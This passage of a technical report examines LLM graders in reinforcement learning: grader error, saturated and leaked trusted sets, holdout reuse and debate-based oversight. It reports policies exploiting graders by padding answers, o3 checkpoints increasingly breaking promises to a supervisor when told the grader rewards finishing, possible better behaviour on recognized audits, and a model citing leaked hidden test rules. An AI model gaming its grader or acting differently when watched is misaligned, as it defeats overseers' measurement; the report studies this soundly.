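Plesner and colleagues got a more reassuring result using rubrics in medicine, law and finance. Policies trained with Gemma 4 26B as the grader scored on average one point out of 100 below those trained with the best grader in each comparison. Grading with Gemma cost an estimated 98.8% less than grading with the reference panel. But they picked Gemma after seeing the results, so a team choosing in advance might do worse. Policies trained with their other low-cost choice, the cheapest grader with at least 80% accuracy, were 2.7 points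 behind on average and 6.2 points behind on the mixed set of HealthBench questions.

Agreement with the panel was an unreliable guide to how well a grader would train. These are the scores of a policy with 8 billion parameters on HealthBench's hard questions:

| Training grader | F1 with the panel | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 |
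| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| No training | – | 0.16 |

Two graders had the same F1 score, but one produced the worst policy and the other produced one of the best. Plesner and colleagues could not determine why the Qwen3 8B grader failed. The LFM2 24B grader still helped this policy model, but it ruined one with 1.7 billion parameters, whose answers shrank from about 800 tokens to a single token.

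### Why the results seem to conflict

The length of training explains part of the difference, and the two studies hardly conflict about short runs. Plesner and colleagues stopped after about 100 steps on HealthBench and 50 on the other tasks. At step 100, the models Mahmoud and colleagues trained against weak and strong graders were also only about one point apart on HealthBench, and the gap grew to four points by step 450. Their "weak" grader agreed with its panel on 83% of medical criteria, which would have been respectable among the graders Plesner and colleagues used.

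The experiments also measured different things. Plesner and colleagues' panel scored policies with the same kind of rubric that supplied the reward, so it could not detect an incomplete rubric. On the legal and finance tasks, the average answer grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to 4,900, close to the 5,000-token limit, and by the end of training the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of answers. The scores don't show how much of the added text was useful. Two people reviewed 50 of one panel member's verdicts and found no errors, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6% and doesn't rule out a bias on later answers.

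Small policies may be less able to exploit a grader, and Plesner and colleagues tested none above 8 billion parameters. But the exploitation rate rose just as much at 32 billion in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, so size alone may not matter much. Skill at the task may matter more. When Arunkumar and colleagues gave a small model more practice before the main training, damage from the sufficiency grader rose from 0.017, which was indistinguishable from zero, to 0.087.

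The type of error matters too, because random errors, unlike a systematic preference for padding, give the policy no pattern to learn. Plesner and colleagues cite their earlier experiment on coding tasks, in which randomly flipping up to 20% of the grades lowered performance by only about one point. Frequent random errors can still do harm. The 15% noise grader above misread at least one feature in about 80% of explanations.

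Agreement scores are also lowered by some errors that have no effect on training, such as being equally strict toward every answer to a question. The outdated-rules grader underrated the policies trained with it by more than 0.3, yet those policies ended within the range of the ones trained on the exact reward.

### Policies that increasingly side with the grader

A policy can exploit a grader without representing it, because some habits earn more reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether policies also act on information about what the grader rewards, using checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

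Their method starts with two copies of a checkpoint. They train one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards, say, double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones, and the other on documents with these preferences reversed. If the copies then write code in the style their grader supposedly rewards, they are following the grader's preference over the users'. The documents need to include both preferences because a copy that learned only the grader's might treat it as the users' preference too.

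Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more often. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and the company's leadership. In another test, the policy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
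|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The trend was weaker on some coding tests, and for some pairs of authorities it was uncertain or slightly negative. The documents also implanted unusually explicit claims about the grader, so the percentages don't estimate how often o3 would break a promise in ordinary use. The results do suggest that training can make a policy more responsive to whatever it has learned about its grader. Such a policy could find a grader's weak points faster than by trial and error. It might also behave better on an audit it recognized, so experts should label answers to ordinary training prompts.

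### What experts should label during training

When experts label fresh answers from successive checkpoints, they should prioritize false passes, because these errors reinforce bad behavior in the policy. In Plesner and colleagues' runs with the 8-billion-parameter policy, a grader's false-pass rate explained nearly four times as much of the variation in policy scores as its false-rejection rate did, but only about a tenth as much as the grader's identity did.

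False rejections still matter. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a school mathematics experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues in which random false rejections did more harm than random false passes. The case for focusing on false passes is strongest when they follow a pattern the policy can learn.

At each checkpoint, experts could label a random sample of the criteria that the grader has newly marked as met, each from a different question, without seeing the grader's verdict. This would measure the exploitation rate with experts in place of the panel. About 55 labels at each of two checkpoints would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 39% to 65%. Detecting a rise from 15% to 21% would take about 640 at each, so a small set can reliably detect only a large rise.

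A smaller random sample of rejected criteria would show whether the grader has become too strict. Experts should also compare some whole answers with answers from an earlier checkpoint, without using the rubric, to catch faults the rubric doesn't cover. If the training reward keeps rising while experts prefer the earlier answers, the team should return to the earlier checkpoint and correct the grader or rubric before training further.

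## Trusted sets that become too easy or out of date

A trusted set can become less useful even if nobody changes it, and the remedy depends on the cause. Models may improve until they answer nearly every question correctly, which leaves few wrong answers to test a grader on. The labeled answers may come from models much weaker than those the team now grades. The right answer may also have changed, for example because a medical society revised a guideline.

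### When nearly every answer is right

Suppose a model is right 97% of the time and experts label 200 of its answers at random. About six will be wrong. If the grader's specificity is 0.7, it will reject about four of those six. The standard error of the estimated specificity is √(0.7 × 0.3/6), or 19 percentage points. A team that saw four rejections out of six could conclude only that specificity is probably between 22% and 96%. To find 100 wrong answers by random sampling, experts would have to label about 3,300 answers, which would take around 280 hours at five minutes each.

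Expert mistakes make this worse. If experts mislabel 3% of answers, they will fail about six of the 194 right ones, so about half of the answers labeled as failures will be correct. The example grader passes most of those, and each pass is scored as an error. The table shows the effect on a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, assuming that its errors are unrelated to the experts'.

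| Answers that are right | Wrong answers among 200 | Standard error of specificity | Apparent failures that are mislabeled | Specificity measured against the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 5 points | 3% | 0.68 |
| 80% | 40 | 7 points | 11% | 0.63 |
| 90% | 20 | 10 points | 22% | 0.57 |
| 97% | 6 | 19 points | 50% | 0.40 |
| 99% | 2 | 32 points | 75% | 0.25 |

At 97%, a second expert can recheck all 12 apparent failures in about an hour. That removes most of the mislabeling, but the team still has only six wrong answers.

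The shortage also affects training. If a policy is correct 97% of the time and its mistakes fall evenly across questions, 78% of groups of eight answers contain no mistakes. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 still rejects at least one answer in 57% of those groups, and the update then favors some correct answers over others that are equally correct.

### FrontierMath Tier 4 and other test sets

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, rose from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that all models together had solved three of the 50 problems when the set appeared on July 11, 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Astra also solved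 the last problem that no model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

Errors in the problems became important as scores rose. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. Mathematicians then checked them, and the revision of June 12 addressed errors in 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven. If all 19 had wrong answer keys, a perfect model could have scored at most 62% on the original version, a limit nobody would have noticed when the best model scored 5%.

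Epoch has published two of the 43 remaining problems and normally reports scores on the other 41, so a score of 97.6% means one wrong answer. A team that collected Astra's answers to test a grader would therefore have only one wrong answer to use, while nearly all the answers from the best model of July 2025 would have been wrong.

Many test sets can no longer separate the best models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured this saturation in 60 test sets with the index e^(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by the gap's standard error. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error. By this measure, 29 of the 60 had high or very high saturation. That count depends on how the index treats the number of questions. When Akhtar and colleagues changed that setting, fewer than a quarter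 of the test sets stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, though their order changed little.

Models still have room to improve on medical benchmarks. LiveMedBench adapts five of HealthBench's seven themes to newer cases. Yan and colleagues report that the best of 38 models, GPT-5.2, scored only 39.2% on it in February 2026. Newer models would probably do better. Some of the missing points may also be grading errors, since the benchmark's grader agreed with physicians much less than physicians agreed with each other.

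### What saturation implies for testing a grader

A saturated task set shows that current models can do the tasks, but not whether a grader can recognize mistakes. In FrontierMath, a program checks the final answers, so the scores don't measure how well language models grade. Old answers to saturated questions can still be useful for testing a grader because they contain many mistakes. A grader that misses those mistakes is probably unfit for newer answers too.

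Models can saturate a task set and still fall short of other standards an expert might apply. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on new research problems in math, had experts judge correctness, exposition and citations separately in October 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems, but only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations. A team can get a better mix of passes and failures by having experts label a criterion that models still often miss, although the result applies only to that criterion.

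The trusted set itself becomes too easy when nearly every grader matches its labels. In one task in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), two graders had almost the same overall accuracy but different strengths:

| Grader | All items | Items marked "nearly agree" | Items marked "ambiguous" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 96.7% | 99.2% | 60.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.5% | 94.4% | 70.2% |

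The error counts imply that only about 8% of the items were ambiguous, roughly 140 per grader, so the ten-point gap on them could be due to chance. But most of the errors were on those items, and an overall accuracy near 97% doesn't show how poorly both graders did on them.

Even when scores on a trusted set are low, the set may no longer separate good graders. On HealthBench's physician labels, the best single grader in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) was 78.5% accurate on held-out items, and more reasoning lowered its accuracy to 77.3%. Physicians agree with one another on 77.5% of HealthBench's cases, so their disagreement may account for much of what looks like grader error. Akhtar and colleagues use the term *stagnation* for sets on which the top performers are indistinguishable but not close to the ceiling. Harder questions won't fix stagnation if unclear criteria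 are the cause.

### Subtle mistakes by stronger models

Even a trusted set with plenty of wrong answers can be a poor test of a grader if weak models wrote those answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models grade one another's answers without a reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from the small Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. To make the comparison fair, they used only problems that every model had answered incorrectly at least once.

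Weaker models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors. Stronger ones tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the grader had few obvious errors to notice. Graders recognized correct answers slightly better when they came from strong models, so the main change was that the graders became too lenient.

A Rogan-Gladen correction that uses an old specificity can therefore make a strong model look almost perfect. If Qwen2.5-72B passed 95% of correct answers from both models, and the stronger model was right 80% of the time, the corrected estimate of the stronger model's accuracy would be 96%.

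Using a stronger grader may not solve this. GPT-4o's advantage as a grader over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B shrank as the models under test got stronger, because both graders missed more of the mistakes. Graders have improved since then, but so have the models they grade. Giving the grader a reference answer or a precise rubric should still help.

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect in the same direction. They trained graders on answers from older, weaker models, then had them pick the right answer from pairs written by newer, stronger models. A choice counted only if the grader made it with the answers shown in both orders. Accuracy on olympiad-style mathematics fell by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points across all nine combinations of grader and training method. One likely reason for the smaller drop is that a grader can be too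 lenient toward both answers and still pick the better one.

Retraining the graders on the newer models' answers raised accuracy on such answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. On the older models' answers, the retrained graders were at most 3.3 points worse than the originals and sometimes better. Losses were smaller on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, so labels may go out of date at different rates in different subjects.

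### When the right answer changes

An expert's correct label can become wrong within a year. If a new guideline rejects a treatment that the labels accept, a grader that follows the guideline will disagree with the labels even though it is right. A team that chooses its grader by agreement with those labels will then favor an outdated grader.

Rerunning the grader on old answers won't reveal this problem. If the grader's knowledge dates from the same period as the labels, the two can keep agreeing on obsolete advice. Someone has to compare the labels with current evidence.

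Yan and colleagues built a partial solution into LiveMedBench. Every week they collect new cases that physicians have answered in online medical communities. A language model compares each piece of the physicians' advice with guidelines and research papers, and the team discards the whole case if any piece contradicts these sources. This is cheaper than having experts review every case, but it depends on the model finding and understanding the right passage. A case that was sound when added would need another check after the guidelines are revised.

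Of the 38 models, 84% scored lower on cases posted after their training data ended. Their knowledge may have been out of date, or the older cases may have been in their training data. Giving models current medical sources recovered much of the loss, which suggests that outdated knowledge was at least part of the problem.

### Renewing a trusted set

Harder items make models give wrong answers again, but they can be too hard. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, contains 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks the proof, so no expert has to grade the attempts. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and four other models scored zero. Such a set has too few right answers to measure a grader's sensitivity. Medical and business advice also has no equivalent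 of Lean, so experts would have to judge harder answers themselves, probably more slowly and with more disagreement.

**Fresh answers from current models** are the direct remedy for labels that cover only crude mistakes, but grading them can take a lot of expert time. First Proof brought together 30 expert reviewers for two days to grade five systems on ten problems, which is more than a day of expert time per solution if every reviewer worked both days in full. The best system solved nine problems, while every submission from the weakest had major errors. A trusted set built from these solutions would therefore get many of its wrong answers from the weakest system, whose mistakes may be the easiest to spot.

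Asking a strong model the same question many times is of limited help, because its answers are often all right or all wrong. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Llama 3.3 70B gave both right and wrong answers to only 34% of MMLU-Pro questions in 20 attempts at each, compared with 79% for the older and smaller Qwen2 7B. New questions also matter if a team has tuned its grader on the old ones. Singh and colleagues' graders did worse on questions they hadn't seen in training in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 10.2 points.

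Oversampling suspected failures makes better use of expert time, but the grader's own rejections are a poor way to choose them. For the model that is right 97% of the time, a sample of 100 rejected and 100 passed answers would contain about 19 wrong answers, compared with six in 200 random ones. But only about one of these would be a false pass, so the estimate of specificity would be no more precise than with 200 random labels.

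A separate warning sign, such as a second grader with different weaknesses, works better. Suppose the second grader flags 10% of answers, including 80% of the wrong ones, regardless of whether the main grader caught them. Experts then label 100 flagged and 100 unflagged answers. With each group weighted by its true share, the standard error of specificity falls from 19 points to about 13, nearly the gain from doubling the number of random labels. However, one wrong answer in the unflagged group can still shift the estimate a lot.

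It is better to record the source behind each label than to rely on expiry dates, because a revised guideline can then trigger a review of only the affected answers. Med Evidence Bench already links its medical claims to specific passages, which makes it practical to find those answers. Expiry dates are simple to apply, but if all labels expire after a year, renewing 200 of them takes about 17 hours at five minutes each. That work is unnecessary for mathematics, where a correct answer stays correct, and comes too late when a guideline changes a month after labeling. Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark creators to decide in advance when they will revise or retire a set. For a grader's trusted set, a sensible rule would also require a minimum number of wrong answers from current models.

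**Item response analysis**, a method from educational testing, can show which existing labels are still informative. It treats graders as the test takers and labeled answers as the questions. The probability that a grader with ability *a* judges an answer of difficulty *d* correctly is

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*k*(*a* − *d*))),

where *k* measures how sharply the answer separates good graders from poor ones. The information it provides about a grader is *k*²*P*(1 − *P*). For the same *k*, an answer that a grader has a 97% chance of judging correctly provides only 12% as much information as one with a 50% chance.

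The analysis needs verdicts from many graders but no new expert labels. It can also flag answers where better graders disagree with the expert label more often than poor graders do. Experts should recheck those labels before anyone removes them. Some will be mistaken or outdated, but others will be correct, and the best graders will be making the same subtle error.

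## Leakage of trusted sets into training and grader development

Scores on a trusted set may rise because the set is now easy for better models, or because its questions or labels have leaked into the policy's training or the grader's development. How much damage a leak does depends on how the material got there.

| What leaks, and where | What it makes unreliable |
|---|---|
| Trusted questions or reference answers, into the policy's training | The policy's score as a guide to new questions |
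| Labeled answers, into the grader's training | The grader's measured error rates, and any average corrected with them |
| Labels, into the grader's instructions or prompt | The same error rates, though usually by less |
| The scores of many candidate graders, into the choice of one | The winner's reported agreement with experts |

Suppose a policy is normally right half the time but has memorized the answers to 40 of 100 trusted questions. It will get about 70 right. Experts will rightly pass those answers, but the 70% score overstates how well the policy will do on new questions. The team can still measure the grader's errors on stored answers from other models, which the leak doesn't affect.

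Leakage into the grader's training does more harm. Suppose the grader from the 200-answer example has memorized the labels of half the set. It then passes 15 of the 100 wrong answers and rejects 5 of the 100 right ones, so its specificity appears to be 0.85 instead of 0.7 and its sensitivity 0.95 instead of 0.9. It still errs as often as before on new answers. If it passes 60% of them, PPI gives a corrected estimate of 55% and Rogan-Gladen gives 56%, although only 50% are right.

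A team can cause the same problem by rewriting a grader's instructions until its grades match the labels, as in GitHub Copilot's tuning loop, and then reporting agreement on those labels. Labeled examples in a grader's prompt are equally useless for checking that grader.

### Choosing the best of fifty graders

Picking the best of many graders on a trusted set can inflate the winner's score, even if no grader has learned anything from the labels. Suppose a team compares fifty graders on the same 100 labels, and each would agree with experts 80% of the time in the long run. The standard error of each measured agreement is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 points. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the fifty is on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean, so the winner's measured agreement is about 89%. The usual 95% interval around 89% runs from 83% to 95%, which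 excludes the true value of 80%.

Five models with ten prompts each are enough to make fifty candidates. Graders built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens the effect. If the errors of every pair of graders have a correlation of 0.5, the winner's excess falls from 9 points to about 6. With 1,000 labels and independent errors, the excess would be just under 3 points.

The usual remedy is to split the trusted set. The team tunes and compares graders on one part as often as it likes, then runs only the chosen grader on the other part, once. On 100 fresh labels, the winner above would score about 80%, give or take 8 points. All answers to one question should go into the same part, because instructions tuned on one answer may reveal what is right about the others. Splitting makes the final test less precise. If the team has 200 labels and reserves 100 for that test,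 the margin of error widens from 5.5 points to 8.

This discipline is hard to keep up. A team disappointed by the final result will want to revise the prompt and test again, but doing so turns the final set into another tuning set.

### Theory of reused test sets

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how misleading a score can be when the test set is reused. They generated 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 random features and a label set by coin flip, and set half of the points aside as the test set. They picked 500 features whose correlation with the labels had the same sign in both halves, and combined them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the test set, although no classifier can beat 50% on coin flips.

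Their *reusable holdout* limits what each test reveals. Applied to graders, it would work like this:

1. Compute the grader's agreement with experts on the tuning labels and on the final labels.
2. If the two are within a threshold, such as four points plus some random noise, report only the figure from the tuning labels.
3. If they differ by more, report the figure from the final labels with noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
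4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

In the coin-flip experiment, this kept the reported accuracy within about four points of the truth. The proof assumes that the final labels are independent draws from the same distribution as future cases. The number of tests can then grow exponentially with the number of labels, as long as only a limited number reveal overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) puts that limit at roughly the square of the number of labels.

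The proof doesn't help with small trusted sets. For fifty graders fixed in advance, about 380 labels are enough to bring every measured agreement within ten points of its true value with 95% confidence. For fifty graders chosen in response to earlier results, Dwork and colleagues' bound requires more than a million labels, even with a budget of one. They don't intend the proof's values for direct use, and they used looser settings in their own experiment.

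*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses the easier problem of reporting only the best result so far. Its mechanism reveals a new score only if it beats the previous best by a margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. In the practical version, the margin is one standard error of the difference. For example, if a new grader and the previous best give different verdicts on 20 of 200 labeled answers, the new score is revealed only if it is more than 2.2 percentage points higher.

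For *k* submissions and *n* labels, the Ladder's error grows at most in proportion to (log *k*/*n*)^(1/3). An ordinary leaderboard's error can grow in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). To demonstrate this, Blum and Hardt submitted random guesses, kept those that got more than half the labels right and combined them by majority vote. With 200 random submissions and 200 evenly divided labels, the combined submission would appear to be about 70% accurate.

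The Ladder also assumes that examples are drawn independently, and its simplest form assumes that each participant has only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Ten teams in one company that test graders on the same set and share their results are similar to one participant with ten accounts.

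Deliberate attacks are a worst case. In a real contest with 1,785 valid submissions, Blum and Hardt found little overfitting, and the Ladder ranked the leaders almost as the ordinary method did. They suggest that people who only check whether a new version clearly beats the last one are in effect already using the Ladder. A small team that logs every test and ignores small gains therefore gets much of the Ladder's benefit without implementing it.

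### Evidence that models have seen test items

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested four public base models, which are models that have not yet had instruction training. Each model was given a few solved examples and a test question, then allowed to keep writing after its answer. Some wrote out more test questions and answers that were not in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and 1% of GSM8K.

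When they marked every recited item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 test sets fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place to last. DeepSeek's average fell from 78.0 to 76.5. This recount may penalize a model for memorized problems it could also solve, and it misses any memorized problems that the model didn't reproduce word for word.

Hidden grading rules can leak too. One task in Terminal-Bench, a test for AI agents, asks for a four-part harmonization in the style of a Bach chorale. When Qin and colleagues asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its list included the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although the task doesn't mention them. While solving tasks normally, the model cited apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automated grader identified these cases, so the counts are approximate. Leaked rubric criteria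 pose a similar risk, because a policy can learn to meet them without improving the qualities they are meant to represent.

Rewritten tests give less direct evidence of leakage. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. On the changed versions, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. Memorization could explain these drops, but so could training on similar tasks or changes that made the tasks harder.

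Most models score lower on LiveMedBench's newer cases, which could reflect either leakage of the older cases or outdated knowledge. Yan and colleagues gave models access to medical sources on cases from January 2026. Qwen3-14B recovered all of the 6.8 points it had lost, while GPT-5.2 recovered only 0.3 of 2.4. The rest of GPT-5.2's drop could come from leakage of the older cases or from the new cases being harder.

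A model that can search the web can find leaked test data while answering, even if it didn't memorize any in training. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) found traces of the test set in a research agent's searches for about 74% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older medical exam set, and 41% of those in the newer MedXpertQA. Most of these traces were information about the test set, not answers.

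### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, which experts checked more than most trusted sets, shows how leakage can combine with bad labels. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented it as a human-validated measure of software engineering ability. Each task is a real bug report from a public code repository, and hidden tests check whether a model's fix is right. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and 500 remained.

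In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 16% of the full set. Some tests required details that weren't in the task description. One imported a function called get_annotation, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.

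OpenAI also had GPT-5 spend up to 15 turns trying to draw memorized material from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Gemini needed only a task's ID.

Leakage helps a model most on the faulty problems, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply the unstated name that the test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which account for six points on the full set. In one case its reasoning mentioned the release that introduced a required but unstated parameter. OpenAI didn't estimate how much of any model's score came from memory, and its probes can't show this, because a model that can recite a fix might have solved the problem without it.

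The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may have a strategic motive for retiring it, since leaked tests can inflate rivals' scores and OpenAI was building its own non-public tests. However, outsiders can check part of OpenAI's case against the benchmark using the examples it published.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, where its probes had found less leakage, but later withdrew the recommendation. The newer set still had broken tasks. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with human supervision judged 27% of the 731 public tasks to be broken, and engineers judged 34% to be broken.

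### Preference leakage between related models

A grader can favor a policy even when neither has seen a trusted item. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the model that wrote a policy's training data is related to the grader. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then graded the trained copies against one another.

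The leakage score is the percentage by which a grader's win rate for its own student exceeds the two graders' average win rate for that student. For GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral 7B students, it was 23.6%. If the students were equally good, that would mean each grader gave its own student about 62% of the wins. But for GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero.

| Relation between data-writing model and grader | Leakage score |
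|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data writer trained on the grader's outputs | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score also depended on the training method, falling to 5.2% when the large models chose between pairs of answers for the student to learn from instead of writing them. The graders could not reliably identify their own students' answers, but a small classifier identified the student correctly 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers in a neutral style cut one pair's score from 17.5% to 9.0%, which suggests that shared style is part of the cause.

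These scores don't show which of the disagreeing graders is right, so Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on pairs that people had judged. In each pair, one answer came from a model trained on outputs from GPT-4 or a related model. GPT-4 wrongly favored that answer more often than it wrongly favored the other, by 17.8 points. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate labeled set cut the gap to 7.3 points, while extra instructions didn't help. To make such an adjustment, a team needs expert labels on answers from policies both related and unrelated to the grader.

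### Defenses and their costs

Testing for leakage afterwards is unreliable. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no detection method consistently reliable. Searches for copied text miss paraphrases. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), researchers tested whether 11 graders could continue essays from two public collections word for word when given the openings. The test flagged none of the 22 pairs of grader and collection, but the researchers call such probes weak detectors. A grader might also have learned an essay's score without being able to reproduce its text.

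Tests for leakage can also raise false alarms. Another common test hides one answer option and asks the model to fill it in. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports some success at this even on entirely new questions, probably because the other options followed a pattern.

A marker string, a unique sequence of characters placed in every file, lets developers filter a set out of their training data. Adding one takes almost no effort, but it works only if developers cooperate, and it doesn't protect copies that omit the string. Limiting how often developers can test, or how much each test reveals, protects against overfitting to the labels but doesn't help once the items are in the training data. Questions written after a model's training ended give better protection, until a later model trains on them.

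Keeping a trusted set private protects against most routes of leakage. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, publishes its rankings and some sample items but keeps its test set private. However, anyone who tests a commercial model has to send the questions to the model's provider. A team can still keep the expert labels to itself.

Outsiders can't find bad labels in a trusted set that is kept secret. FutureHouse could audit Humanity's Last Exam, and Borgohain and Mariathas could reanalyze HealthBench, only because the material was public. A reasonable compromise is to publish a random half of a grader's trusted set and keep the other half private. Higher agreement between the grader and the labels on the public half would then be a sign of leakage, although with 100 labels in each half, a difference between 90% and 80% agreement is only two standard errors. Independent experts could check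 the private half under a confidentiality agreement.

If a team regularly replaces some of its private labels, each label only has to stay secret until it is retired. Replacing 50 of 200 labels every quarter takes about four hours of expert time at five minutes per label, and the team can publish the retired labels for others to check. The team should run the grader on both the old and new items for one round, because otherwise it could mistake a change in the items for a change in the grader.

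## Tasks that available experts cannot label

A team can build, renew and protect a trusted set only if someone can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Experts may lack the time, information or skill to do so. The team can pay for more of their time and give them missing information, such as a patient's test results. A lack of skill is harder to fix, because a new proof may be beyond every mathematician the team can reach. Users can't check such answers either, so the grader's verdict matters most on these tasks, where its errors are also hardest to measure.

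Some answers are hard to produce but easy to check. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take years of computing, while multiplying them to confirm the result takes an instant. Research proofs written in ordinary prose are hard both to produce and to check. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes their correctness as hard to establish without expert review, and Epoch AI calls checking them extremely labor-intensive.

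Sometimes experts can give part of a label. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers questions that cross specialties, where a cardiologist may know only that one option is wrong. Suppose each question has four options and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. The specialist will then rule out a model's wrong answer a third of the time, so if specialists rule out 10% of the model's answers, about 30% are wrong. But if the model's mistakes are mostly plausible options that specialists seldom rule out, this estimate will be too low.

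### Non-experts with help

*Sandwiching* studies test whether people can, with help, judge answers beyond their own ability. Cotra proposed the design in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues tried it in 2022. As *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes it, a non-expert who can't judge the task alone supervises a capable model using some aid, and experts who can judge the task score the result. The gap between non-expert and expert performance measures how well the aid works. Researchers hope that an aid that lifts non-experts to expert level today will also help experts with tasks beyond their own ability.

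One such aid is *debate*, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides. It relies on the assumption that a false answer is harder to defend than to refute. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true and a false statement in three short turns each. People chose between the statements before and after reading the debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, a single model argued for one of the statements and answered questions, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

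The improvement was statistically significant, but the final accuracy was low. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group, so the 95% interval around 57.6% runs from roughly 48% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers also balanced the groups so that about half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic, which left room for correction.

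Labels of this quality would make a poor trusted set. If they are right 57.6% of the time and their errors are independent of the graders', a grader with 90% accuracy would agree with them on 56% of answers, and one with 70% accuracy would agree on 53%. Selecting labels by confidence helps. Judgments made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the judgments. Votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time.

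The comparison group was also at a disadvantage because its model had to defend the false statement half the time. In practice, a person can ask a model for its own answer, which is called *open consultancy*. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which aids for human judges did no better than open consultancy. According to the paper, there was no known published test in which human judges using such an aid had beaten open consultancy with a modern frontier model.

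### Critiques for a weaker grader

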